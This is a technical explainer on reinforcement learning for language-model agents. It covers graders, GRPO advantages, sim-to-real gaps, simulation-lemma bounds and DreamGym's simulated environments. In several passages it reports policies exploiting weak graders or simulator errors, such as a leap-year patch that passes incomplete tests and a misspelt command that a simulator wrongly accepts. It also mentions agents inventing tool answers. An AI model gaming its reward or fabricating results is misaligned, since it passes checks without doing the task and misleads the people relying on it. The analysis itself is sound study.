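# How realistic environments and good metrics limit reinforcement learning for language models

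## What are the environment and the metric when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a longer stage in which the model learns to predict text. They need an environment for the model to act in and a metric that turns what the model did into a number. The environment usually imitates the codebases, websites and offices where people will later use the model. The metric usually measures something close to what the developers want, because what they actually want is nearly always harder to measure.

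Researchers first used reinforcement learning on language models to make chatbots more helpful and less toxic. The scores came from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons to predict which output they would prefer. Preference is subjective, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* points out, whereas a program can check the answer to a maths or coding problem and score it as 1 or 0. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, say the shift to checkable answers began with OpenAI's model o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek then published its own version in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a model whose reward depended on whether the final answer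 was right, not on the reasoning that led to it. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek still used a reward model in a later stage of training aimed at helpfulness.

Laboratories have since moved towards agent environments, such as code repositories, copies of websites, spreadsheets and customer databases, where the model may take dozens of actions before it receives any score. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a move from data engineering to environment engineering, because an environment, unlike a fixed dataset, can grow harder as the model improves. Simulated environments also add a source of error. Most maths problems involve no simulation, so only the metric can be at fault, but a copy of a company's sales software can also differ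 from the original.

### One training step on one bug

Developers can turn a small bug, such as a date function in an open-source library that fails on 29 February, into training material by writing a *task*. The task consists of a starting situation, an instruction to fix the function, and a *grader*, which turns an attempt into a score. Here the grader is a test suite, a set of short programs that call the function and compare its results with the correct ones. The *environment* is what the model acts on: the files, the command line, the installed packages, and the rules that determine how they respond. Barber and Denain warn that people in the field use these words loosely, and that older writing on reinforcement learning counts the reward as part of the environment.

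Getting old code to run takes work because packages it depends on have changed or disappeared. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, describes one way to do it. A software agent starts from a bare Linux container (an isolated environment for running software), fetches the repository as it was before a human fixed the bug, and installs whatever is missing until the existing tests run. The builders then run the relevant tests five times. The tests that target the bug must fail before the human fix and pass after it, and the relevant tests of everything else must pass both before and after. The builders discard tasks whose test results vary between runs.

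The *policy* is the language model, treated as a rule that gives probabilities to possible next actions. It receives the instruction and writes some reasoning and a command, perhaps a search for the function's name. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), which trains models to repair machine-learning code, a surrounding program extracts the command from the text, runs it in the container and returns the output. The policy then writes its next command. The attempt ends when the policy calls a finishing tool, writes a reply with no command in it, writes too many malformed commands, or runs out of turns, text or time. However the attempt ends, the grader scores the container as the policy left it.

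A *rollout* is one complete attempt of this kind, from the prompt to the final score. For repository bugs, a rollout typically has 15 to 50 actions, and each bug typically gets 8 to 16 rollouts, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

The grader can report the fraction of tests that pass, or give 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, prefer the all-or-nothing score because a fraction rewards patches that pass some tests but take the wrong approach to the repair. Either score is a *proxy metric*, a measurable score that training optimises in place of the *true objective*, which here is a date function that works, in code the library's maintainers would be willing to keep.

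### From scores to weights

A score alone does not indicate how the policy should change. A pass on an easy bug is unremarkable, and a pass on a hard one is worth reinforcing. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek, handles this by comparing each rollout with other rollouts on the same task. For a group of *n* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the *advantage* of rollout *i* is

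*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy attempts the date bug eight times and two attempts pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

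This calculation divides the sum of the squared deviations by eight, as in Li and colleagues' formula. Some software divides by seven, which gives advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, though for a fixed group size the choice only rescales every advantage by the same factor.

The training procedure then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its probabilities. This makes each token (piece of text) that the policy wrote in a passing rollout somewhat more probable, and each one it wrote in a failing rollout somewhat less. Only the policy's own tokens count, so Pu and colleagues mask out the text that the terminal returned. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops rewarding changes that push the ratio of new to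 old outside a set range, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. Many versions also subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting policy's. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops this penalty on the ground that long reasoning requires the model to move far from where it began. Pu and colleagues keep it because their training returns many times to a small pool of tasks, and without the penalty the policy's behaviour becomes less varied.

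After the update, the new policy attempts the next batch of tasks, and the cycle repeats.

The method is crude because it assigns one advantage to the whole rollout. If the policy finds the right file at once, understands the leap-year rule, and then breaks the patch with a careless last edit, the whole attempt receives −0.58. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that this shared advantage cannot separate a useful step from the later edit that spoiled it. The useful step should appear more often in passing rollouts, so averaging should eventually credit it, but that takes many rollouts.

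### Groups that give no signal

If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. (The standard deviation is zero as well, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The task then contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, and the computing time spent on those eight rollouts is wasted. The formula gives these values for a group of eight:

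| Rollouts that pass | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among GRPO's biases, because dividing by a small standard deviation inflates the advantages on tasks that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails. On a very hard task, a single lucky rollout gets a much larger advantage than any other rollout in its group.

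If each rollout passes independently with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *n* rollouts is mixed, with at least one pass and one failure, is 1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a task with a 5% pass rate, Pu and colleagues put this at 34% with eight rollouts and 81% with thirty-two. They argue that other researchers who found the hardest tasks harmful, and removed them, had sampled too little. *DAPO* instead keeps sampling new prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. Of the techniques that *DAPO* added one after another to plain GRPO, this one brought the largest gain, from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024. The drawback is that getting a mixed group can take many attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that if the policy keeps attempting one task until it has both a pass and a failure, it needs 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 attempts on average. That is 3 at a pass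 rate of 50%, 20 at 5%, and 100 at 1%.

Several people who build environments gave Barber and Denain similar numbers. They want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that the ones that look impossible become solvable as training continues. Once the pass rate on a task reaches about 70%, a laboratory might replace the task with a harder one.

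These are rules of thumb from anonymous interviews, but the formula supports the lower limit. At a 2% pass rate, a group of eight attempts is mixed, with both passes and failures, only 15% of the time, and a group of sixty-four is mixed 73% of the time. The formula does not explain the upper limit, because at a 70% pass rate a group of eight is still mixed 94% of the time. A laboratory that retires a task at that point presumably does so because the model can learn more from harder tasks.

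### The environment as a decision process

The standard mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. For the date bug, its five parts are as follows.

- The *state* is the full condition of the environment at a given moment: every file, every installed package, every running program.
- The *actions* are what the policy may do, such as running a command or editing a file.
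- The *transitions* are the probabilities of each next state, given the present state and the action. For most commands on a quiet machine the result is certain. For a download over a bad connection it is not.
- The *reward* is the number that comes back, in this case zero until the end and then the grader's verdict.
- The *discount* is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.61 of its face value.

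The goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. GRPO with a single score at the end of a response does not discount rewards, and it gives every token in the response the same advantage regardless of position.

A language model never receives the full state, only the instruction and the outputs of its own commands. Its input doesn't include the contents of a file it has not opened, for example. Li and colleagues therefore use the partially observable version of the process, which adds *observations*, the information the environment reveals about its state. The policy chooses each action based on the whole history of observations and actions.

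### The gap between the simulation and the world

Training happens in a simulated process, and people use the model in a real one. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the robotics definition of the *sim-to-real gap*, which is the policy's score in the simulation minus its score on the same measure in the real setting. A policy that fixes 60% of bugs in training containers and 50% of comparable bugs in working repositories has a gap of ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues trace such gaps to observations, actions, transitions and rewards. An environment's *fidelity* is how closely it matches the world in these four respects.

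Their main example for observations is language. Developers train and test tool-using models mostly on English requests, but much of the world does not write in English. In *Lost in Execution*, Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026) translated the requests in an English benchmark into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and left the functions in English. In the benchmark, a model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and the error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from China, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

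Most of the added errors in Chinese came from models writing function inputs in Chinese. For example, when asked in Chinese for the weather in New York, a model would pick the right weather function but write the city's name in Chinese characters, which the English-only function could not use. To check that comprehension was not to blame, Luo and colleagues translated everything except the words that had to go into the function. Errors fell, and some models did as well as in English or better. In Igbo, models seldom copied Igbo words into the function, but they misunderstood the request more often.

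The figures need some care because the requests were single questions without any follow-up, and the scoring demanded an exact match, so a harmless synonym counted as an error even in English. The rule that arguments must be in English is also specific to this benchmark. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) instead scores an argument as consistent when it is in the *user's* language. A policy that learned one rule in training would fail wherever the other applies. Newer models still make language-related errors. *BabelArena* (2026) sorted 1,600 failed attempts by agents that included GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Language-related errors, mainly in tool use, made up a larger share of failures in Tamil than in any other language tested, although other kinds of failure were more common overall.

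*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from faults that users of real agent software reported. Its example of a fault in actions is two tools with the same name. Each tool has its own name in training, but in one reported case two servers registered identical names and the agent software froze. For transitions, the benchmark makes the first tool call fail with a timeout or a similar temporary error, and gives full credit to a model that retries correctly. One small model, whose reinforcement learning had used only clean examples, often did not retry. In 47% of its failures, it wrote a message, typically saying that the tool seemed to have failed, and made no second call.

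A training grader that checks only for the correct answer gives the same reward whether the model used a slow, expensive tool or a cheap one, but a company paying for the tools cares about the difference. Zhou and colleagues offered models a tool whose name ended in "Fast" or "Budget" but whose description listed a higher cost, and the models tended to choose based on the name rather than the listed cost.

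Across 21 models, accuracy fell by less than 5 points when Zhou and colleagues disturbed observations, by 10 to 20 when they disturbed the available actions, by about 30 for transitions and by about 40 for the information on cost and speed. These figures don't establish that observations matter least, because the observation faults were typing errors and rephrasings, which language models handle well. Switching from English to Chinese also changes the observations, and it lowered the scores of the five models in Liu and colleagues' comparison by 15 to 41 points. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, found that disturbing what tools send back did the most damage, but they group tool outputs with observations, while Zhou and colleagues count a garbled tool reply as a transition fault. The ranking depends a good deal on which faults a benchmark includes and how it classifies them.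 All of these studies also imitate real conditions by adding faults to a benchmark, so they estimate the gap between benchmarks and real use without observing a model at work.

### Simulation, reward and evaluation

A policy can score as well in the real world as in simulation and still do the task badly. Suppose the tests for the date function cover only 2024 and 2028, and the policy learns to write patches that treat every fourth year as a leap year. Those patches pass the tests in both the training container and the maintainers' repository, so the sim-to-real gap is zero, but they wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year.

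The fault there is a mismatch between the *training reward* and the *true objective*, and a better container would do nothing to cure it. Liu and colleagues list a badly specified reward among the sources of the sim-to-real gap, which is fair when the real setting applies a different measure. It helps to keep the two apart all the same, because they call for different repairs and can occur separately. If the true objective is also a percentage, say the share of bugs properly fixed, the total disappointment splits into two parts:

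simulated score − true success = (simulated score − real score) + (real score − true success)

If a model's fixes pass the tests for 60% of bugs in simulation and 50% in the world, and 40% of bugs are properly fixed, the *mismatch between simulation and world* accounts for ten points and the gap between passing the tests and properly fixing the bug accounts for another ten. Work on the simulation can only reduce the first gap. Reducing the second requires better tests, and builders of environments rank that problem first, mostly because models find unintended ways to get a high score. "Soundness matters most," one of them told Barber and Denain.

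The *evaluation score* also differs from the true objective, because developers measure the trained policy on a benchmark whose grader has faults of its own. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) re-examined results on a multilingual test and found that one model's Bengali score rose from 45.2 to 86.4 on the same answers when only the pattern used to extract the final answer from its text changed. With corrected translations as well, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 98.8 and 100 in all eleven languages, compared with 82.4 in French and 97.6 in English on the original version. A developer who trusted the original scores might have spent months training the model to fix a weakness in French that it hardly had. A benchmark can also overstate performance. If the benchmark for the date library reuses the training tests, the every-fourth-year patch counts as a success again, and the results don't reveal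 the error.

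## How do errors in a simulation limit the real gain?

A simulation that is slightly wrong at every step can be badly wrong about a whole task, because each error changes the situation at the next step. The *simulation lemma* limits how much these errors can add up. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved it in 2002 for reinforcement learning in general, and later papers restate it with different constants. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use it to analyse DreamGym, their system for training an agent in an environment whose responses come from a second language model. The derivation below follows their version.

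### The simulation lemma

The *value* of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. If no single reward exceeds *R* and the discount is *g*, no value exceeds *R*/(1 − *g*), which is the sum of *R* + *gR* + *g*²*R* and so on. The reward error *e*ᵣ is the largest difference between the real and simulated reward for any action in any state. The transition error *e*ₚ is the largest *total variation* between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next, also for any action in any state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a download fails 3% of the time in reality and 2% of the time in the simulation, and everything else matches, the total variation is 0.01.

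For every policy, the lemma then gives

difference between real and simulated value ≤ *e*ᵣ/(1 − *g*) + 2*gRe*ₚ/(1 − *g*)²

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in any state is the immediate reward plus *g* times the value of the next state. Let *D* be the largest difference between the policy's real and simulated values in any state. That difference has three possible sources.

1. The immediate rewards differ, by at most *e*ᵣ.
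2. The next states have different probabilities. This changes the average value of the next state by at most 2*e*ₚ times the highest possible value, *R*/(1 − *g*). After discounting, the contribution is at most 2*gRe*ₚ/(1 − *g*).
3. From the same next state onward, the real and simulated values differ again, by at most *D*. After discounting, that adds at most *gD*.

So *D* ≤ *e*ᵣ + 2*gRe*ₚ/(1 − *g*) + *gD*. Moving *gD* to the left and dividing by 1 − *g* gives the lemma.

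Suppose the largest reward is 1 and both errors are 0.01. At a discount of 0.9, the highest possible value is 10 and the bound is 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9. At a discount of 0.98, the highest possible value is 50 and the bound is 0.5 + 49 = 49.5, so a policy worth 50 in the simulation is guaranteed a value of only 0.5 in reality.

Nearly all of that increase comes from the transition term. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − *g*), is roughly the number of steps that count, which is 10 in the first case and 50 in the second. The policy loses at most *e*ᵣ to reward error at each of those steps. A transition error can happen at any step and can put the policy in the wrong state, where it may lose all the reward it would have earned afterwards, so the loss from transition errors grows with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this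 as the reason why some researchers who train in learned simulators keep simulated rollouts to fewer than ten steps. An agent that needs fifty commands to fix a bug cannot finish within that limit.

The bound also limits how much worse the policy that is best in the simulation (B) can perform in reality than the policy that is best there (A). The simulation can undervalue A and overvalue B by at most the bound each, and B scores at least as well as A in the simulation, so A's real value can exceed B's by at most twice the bound. With errors of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, a policy trained to perfection in the simulation could fall short of A's real value by up to 3.8 out of 10.

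### A tighter bound

These figures overstate the danger, partly because the transition term above includes a factor of 2 that is unnecessary when rewards are never negative. In that case, moving 1% of the probability from the best possible state to the worst lowers the expected value by at most 1% of the highest value. The original lemma, as given in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), has a transition term half as large.

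The step-by-step argument has a further flaw. It lets the simulation misplace another *e*ₚ of the probability at every step without end. At 1% a step, it has misplaced everything after 100 steps and twice everything after 200, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and simulated probabilities of being in each state. At least a fraction 1 − *e*ₚ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − *e*ₚ)ᵗ remains after *t* steps. At 1% a step, 37% is left after 100 steps. For a largest reward of 1, adding up the discounted rewards on this basis gives

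difference between real and simulated value ≤ 1/(1 − *g*) − (1 − *e*ᵣ)/(1 − *g*(1 − *e*ₚ))

With both errors at 0.01, the three versions compare as follows.

| Discount | Highest possible value | Lemma as derived above | With the transition term halved | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 16.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 199 | 100 | 50.3 |

Lobel and Parr construct a case that exactly reaches the bound in the last column, so no one can improve on it without further assumptions. In one environment, the policy stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. In the other, the same state gives a reward of 0.99, and at every step there is a 1% chance of falling into a state with no reward and no way out, much like a crash that ends a working session. The tight bound reduces the problem of long tasks but doesn't remove it, because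 at a discount of 0.99, twice the bound is still more than the highest possible value.

Coding agents usually train on a single score at the end, with no discount, and the overlap argument also applies to them. If the grader is the same in both settings, the real and simulated success rates after *n* actions differ by at most 1 − (1 − *e*ₚ)ⁿ. With a 1% error per action, the maximum difference is 14 percentage points after 15 actions and 39 after 50. A policy that fixes 60% of bugs in simulation with 50 actions each might therefore fix anywhere from 21% to 99% in reality. Reducing the error to 0.1% lowers the maximum difference to 5 points.

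### DreamGym's guarantee of real improvement

Chen and colleagues turn the lemma into a condition under which an update made in simulation must also help in reality. Let δ be the largest KL divergence between the new policy and the old one in any state, and let *V* be the highest possible value, *R*/(1 − *g*). Then

real gain ≥ estimated gain in simulation − 4*gV*δ/(1 − *g*)² − 2 × (the bound in the simulation lemma)

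The estimated gain measures how much better the new policy's actions are than the old policy's, averaged over the states that the old policy visits in the simulation. The middle term, the *trust-region penalty*, accounts for the estimate becoming unreliable as the new policy visits other states. The last term is twice the lemma's bound because the simulation may both overvalue the new policy and undervalue the old one.

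The constants are consistent with the original trust-region paper (Schulman and colleagues, 2015), where the penalty has the same factor of 4*g*/(1 − *g*)², multiplied by the largest advantage that any single action can have over the old policy's average. Chen and colleagues replace this advantage with *V*, which is valid because no advantage can be larger than *V*, but it makes the penalty grow with the cube of the horizon. The theorem also requires δ to hold in every state, whereas GRPO's clipping and KL penalty only discourage large changes.

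The conditions for the guarantee are very hard to meet with realistic numbers, because a small change in a policy can bring only a small gain. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far probabilities can move for a given KL divergence, caps the estimated gain at *V*√(δ/2)/(1 − *g*). Subtracting the penalty and choosing the most favourable δ leaves at most *V*/(32*g*), or about 0.35 out of 10 at a discount of 0.9. This is far below twice the lemma's bound, which is 3.8 with 1% errors, so the theorem could not certify any update under those conditions, however good it was.

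Developers can avoid the trust-region penalty, though. They need it only to predict the new policy's simulated value before running it, and running a policy in a simulator takes little compute. If they measure the simulated value before and after training, the real gain is at least the measured gain minus twice the simulation error, regardless of the number of updates in between. With the tight bound at a discount of 0.9, a simulated gain of more than 1.83 out of 10 therefore guarantees some real improvement.

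### How much fidelity the theorem requires

Chen and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a training environment needs correct rewards and transitions that are consistent with the domain, but need not copy the original exactly. DreamGym's version of a shopping site, for example, gives the agent a plain list of the items on the page without the underlying HTML, and the theorem compares this with the real site reduced to the same kind of list. Errors in page layout cannot affect the bound because layout is not part of the state.

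*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a room with a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the room's appearance badly, but it still gives every policy exactly the right value as long as the static doesn't affect the task.

A simplified simulator can omit details that the policy needs. For example, a simulator that strips out page headers as clutter loses necessary information when a header carries the notice that the user's session has expired. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) explicitly assumes in its analysis that the simplified state retains enough information for some set of transition rules to reproduce the real value of every policy.

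The bound also depends on transition error, measured as the largest error for any action in any state, however rare. Most software is deterministic, so a command in a given state has one correct result. If the simulator always returns a different result for one command in one state, the total variation there is 1, *e*ₚ is 1, and the bound covers the whole range of possible values. Read strictly, the theorem guarantees nothing about a simulator with even one such mistake, so it requires more accuracy than the phrase "domain-consistent" suggests.

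Chen and colleagues write that both errors can be very small in practice, even with little training data, but they do not estimate either one. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to transition error. Seven leading models were given the complete state of a simulated tool, the call to it and its source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the state. Their predictions were checked against the results of running the real code. The models correctly left the state alone on at least 99% of calls that changed nothing, but the best models got the new state exactly right on 23% of calls that changed something. When only one real outcome is possible, total variation is 1 minus the probability that the simulator produces that outcome, so an accuracy of 23% corresponds to an average error of 0.77.

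That figure overstates the errors that would matter in training. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran without step-by-step reasoning, while DreamGym's simulator reasons before it answers and was trained on the environment it simulates. An exact match also requires details such as clock times, which no model could predict and few tasks depend on. Most of the state-changing calls altered three or more fields. Still, an average of 0.77 is so far from 0.01 that calling the error "very small" requires a measurement to support it. The failures were also hard to notice. With four of the models, when a call should have changed at least three fields and the predicted state was wrong, the tool's reply was still correct in 50 to 64% of cases. An agent receives the reply, so it would continue without noticing the error.

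### Errors on the policy's path

Policies trained in a simulation can transfer well even when the theoretical bound is too loose to guarantee it. On a shopping benchmark, policies trained entirely in DreamGym came close to, and in some cases beat, policies trained on 80,000 real steps. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound in 525 small environments. The bound held in all of them, but the actual difference was typically about a sixty-fifth of what the bound allowed, and in the worst case it was 99.95%. Differences close to the bound are therefore possible but unusual, at least in environments with smooth, deterministic rules like these.

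A more useful quantity is the error averaged over the states that a policy visits. With A again the best policy in reality and B the best in simulation, and with known rewards between 0 and 1, the result in Rigter and colleagues' paper is

A's real value − B's real value ≤ 2*g*/(1 − *g*)² × (average transition error on A's path + average transition error on B's path)

Both averages are over the states and actions that the policies reach in the simulator. If the error is the same everywhere, the weighted formula gives twice the transition part of the lemma. If errors are rare, it gives a much tighter bound. For example, if the simulator is completely wrong about one command that each policy uses once every 10,000 steps, the lemma guarantees nothing, but the weighted formula limits the loss to 0.036 out of 10 at a discount of 0.9, and to 0.98 out of 50 at a discount of 0.98.

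Training changes B's path, so nobody knows it until training is over. Suppose the simulated terminal accepts a misspelt installation command as if it had worked. At first the policy hardly ever makes that mistake. But if one rollout makes it and passes while the rest of its group fails, GRPO raises the probability of the misspelling. If this happens often enough, an error that affected one step in 10,000 can appear in every rollout. The average measured before training would not have revealed this problem. As Dann and colleagues point out, a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

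Policies can also drift into error without any such reward. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulators made from language models, describes a recurring failure in which agents explore states absent from the simulator's training data, and its responses depart from those of any real environment. One version of the lemma in Luo and colleagues' survey includes a separate term for this, based on the KL divergence between the new policy and the one that collected the simulator's training data. With a discount of 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the largest possible return is 10, and a divergence of 0.0001 adds 2.8 to the bound. Like the other terms, this is a worst case, but it is a reason to collect new real data as the policy changes.

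*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that an imperfect simulator cannot rank every pair of policies correctly, except in degenerate cases such as an environment where all policies have the same value. If the rankings under simulated and real transitions differ at all, some policy is better than another in simulation but worse in reality. The proof considers small changes to a policy. Unless the simulated and real values always rise fastest in the same direction, some small change raises one value and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that are already nearly optimal.

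The theorem does not show that the reversals are large or common, and it covers only finite environments whose full state the policy can observe. To limit the size of reversals, the paper uses Lobel and Parr's bound to calculate a *safe horizon*, the number of steps within which one policy cannot outscore another by more than a chosen margin in simulation and score lower by more than the same margin in reality. With a margin of 1, the reward for one perfect step, the safe horizon is 11 steps at a transition error of 1% and 21 steps at an error of 0.25%. Cutting the error to a quarter therefore roughly doubles the safe horizon.

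Whenever a faulty simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward function would do the same in the real environment. The reverse is not always true. If reward depends only on the action, not the state, a faulty reward function can favour the wrong action, but errors in the simulated transitions cannot.

### Where to spend effort on accuracy

If the errors that matter are those a policy can reach and exploit, a developer should look for those first. Dann and colleagues treat building a simulator as a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. To find such policies, they reward an agent in the real environment for reaching places where the simulator's predictions are wrong. They add what it finds to the training data, retrain the simulator and repeat.

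They tried this on standard control problems, such as swinging up a pendulum and making a simple robot hop. In five environments, the method reduced prediction error in the sensitive regions, such as contact with the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on data that under-represented those regions. On the pendulum, error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, which is worthwhile if the sensitive region decides the outcome. In a separate test on four tasks, they trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real score on all four tasks, while those trained in simulators built from an ordinary agent's experience failed on three.

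The "real" environments in these tests were physics programs, and each simulator had a million steps of access to one. Developers often build a simulator for a language-model agent to avoid needing that kind of access. The principle should still hold with less access, since a few hundred real runs of the current policy would reveal simulator errors in the situations it reaches, which a much larger set of old recordings might miss. None of these studies tested this on a language model.

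The developer also has to divide the budget between transition data and reward data. Timor and colleagues assume that each error falls as a power of the amount of data, and find the split that minimises their bound for a given budget. At that split, the last dollar spent on either kind of data reduces the bound by the same amount. Other things being equal, the developer should collect relatively more samples of whichever kind is cheaper or has the larger remaining error, and more transition samples when the horizon is long.

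In their test environment, ten times as much data cut the squared error in predicted rewards about ninefold, but cut the squared error in predicted transitions by only 22%. At that rate, halving the transition error would take more than 500 times as much data. Some difference is expected, because a reward is a single number while a next state has many parts. But the size of the difference should not guide budgets, because the environment was a small random neural network and the learner had the same architecture. People's preferences about essays are much harder to learn than the rewards in this environment, and a model of those preferences can also limit the real gain. With theoretical worst-case constants, the formula for the split typically recommended a ratio about 2,000 times too high. It was accurate with sensitivities measured in the environment itself, but measuring them may be impractical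 for a large system.

### Events that the simulator never produces

A policy can succeed much less often in reality than in simulation if the simulation omits a rare event. Suppose a real tool times out on 2% of calls and the simulated one never does. If everything else matches, the transition error is 0.02. Over a task with 30 calls, about 45% of real rollouts will include at least one timeout. If the policy cannot handle timeouts, a success rate of 60% in the simulation falls to about 33% in reality.

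Training in that simulator cannot correct the weakness. GRPO changes the probabilities of tokens that the policy wrote in its rollouts, and the policy never wrote anything after a timeout. A policy that would retry the call gets the same simulated score as one that would give up or invent the tool's answer, so the training doesn't favor retrying. The policy's response to a timeout will come from its earlier training, perhaps altered by side effects of the new training. The small model in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark had this sort of gap in its training, and it often failed to retry after reinforcement learning on clean examples.

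A simulator can usefully produce timeouts more often than the real tool does. If only 2% of calls time out, many groups of rollouts on short tasks will contain no timeout, so a developer can raise the rate to give the policy more practice. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that simulated training with controlled disturbances raised scores by 12.3 points on MCPMark, a test of tool use, and by 16.3 points on WideSearch, a test of broad web research, far more than simulated training without them. For search agents, the disturbances included misleading snippets in the search results, and these agents reached 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live search engine. The simulator was less faithful than the live engine in that it produced difficulties more often than the real web does. The reported gains are for all the disturbances together, so it is unknown how much came from practice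 with any single fault, such as a timeout.

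## Can a language model stand in for the software an agent will use?

A language model can simulate a website or a tool because an agent interacts with both mostly through text. The agent sends an action, such as a click or a function call, and the model reads the history and writes what the software would have sent back. The real software doesn't have to run, so nobody has to repair old code, reset accounts between rollouts or pay for each call to it.

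Agents trained in software simulated by a language model often do about as well on benchmarks as agents trained on the benchmarks' own software. But when researchers check the simulations step by step, the models are usually wrong about how a tool call affected the stored data.

### How DreamGym simulates a website

The theorem behind DreamGym gives no guarantee at realistic error rates, so the case for the system rests on its experiments. Chen and colleagues built DreamGym from three parts.

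The *experience model* simulates the environment. At each step it receives the task instruction, the history of states and actions, the agent's new action, and a few similar past steps. It writes out its reasoning about what the action would do, then writes the next state and the reward. If the agent searches a shop for red running shoes, the next state is a list of shoes with prices and buttons. An invalid action leads to a failure state. The reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, so the experience model also has to judge whether the agent has succeeded.

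Chen and colleagues built the experience model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They gathered recordings of agents using the benchmark software and had a stronger language model explain why each action led to its result. They then fine-tuned the small model to write both the explanation and the next state.

The *replay buffer* supplies the similar past steps. It starts with real recordings and adds new rollouts during training, which keeps the examples close to what the current policy does. But the new rollouts are simulated, so the buffer can later give the experience model its own mistakes as examples.

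The *task generator* is the experience model with a different prompt that asks for variations on existing tasks. It selects tasks whose rewards vary most within a group of rollouts. The variance is *p*(1 − *p*) for a pass rate *p*, so this favours tasks with pass rates near 50%. Chen and colleagues treat a mixture of passes and failures as a sign that a task is feasible. But the experience model also assigns the rewards, so a task that is impossible on the real site might still produce that mixture.

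### DreamGym's results

Chen and colleagues tested the trained policies on the software of three benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebArena has working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a code host. The table gives success rates in percent for a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with GRPO. A transition is one action and its result.

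| Where the policy trained | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark software only | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
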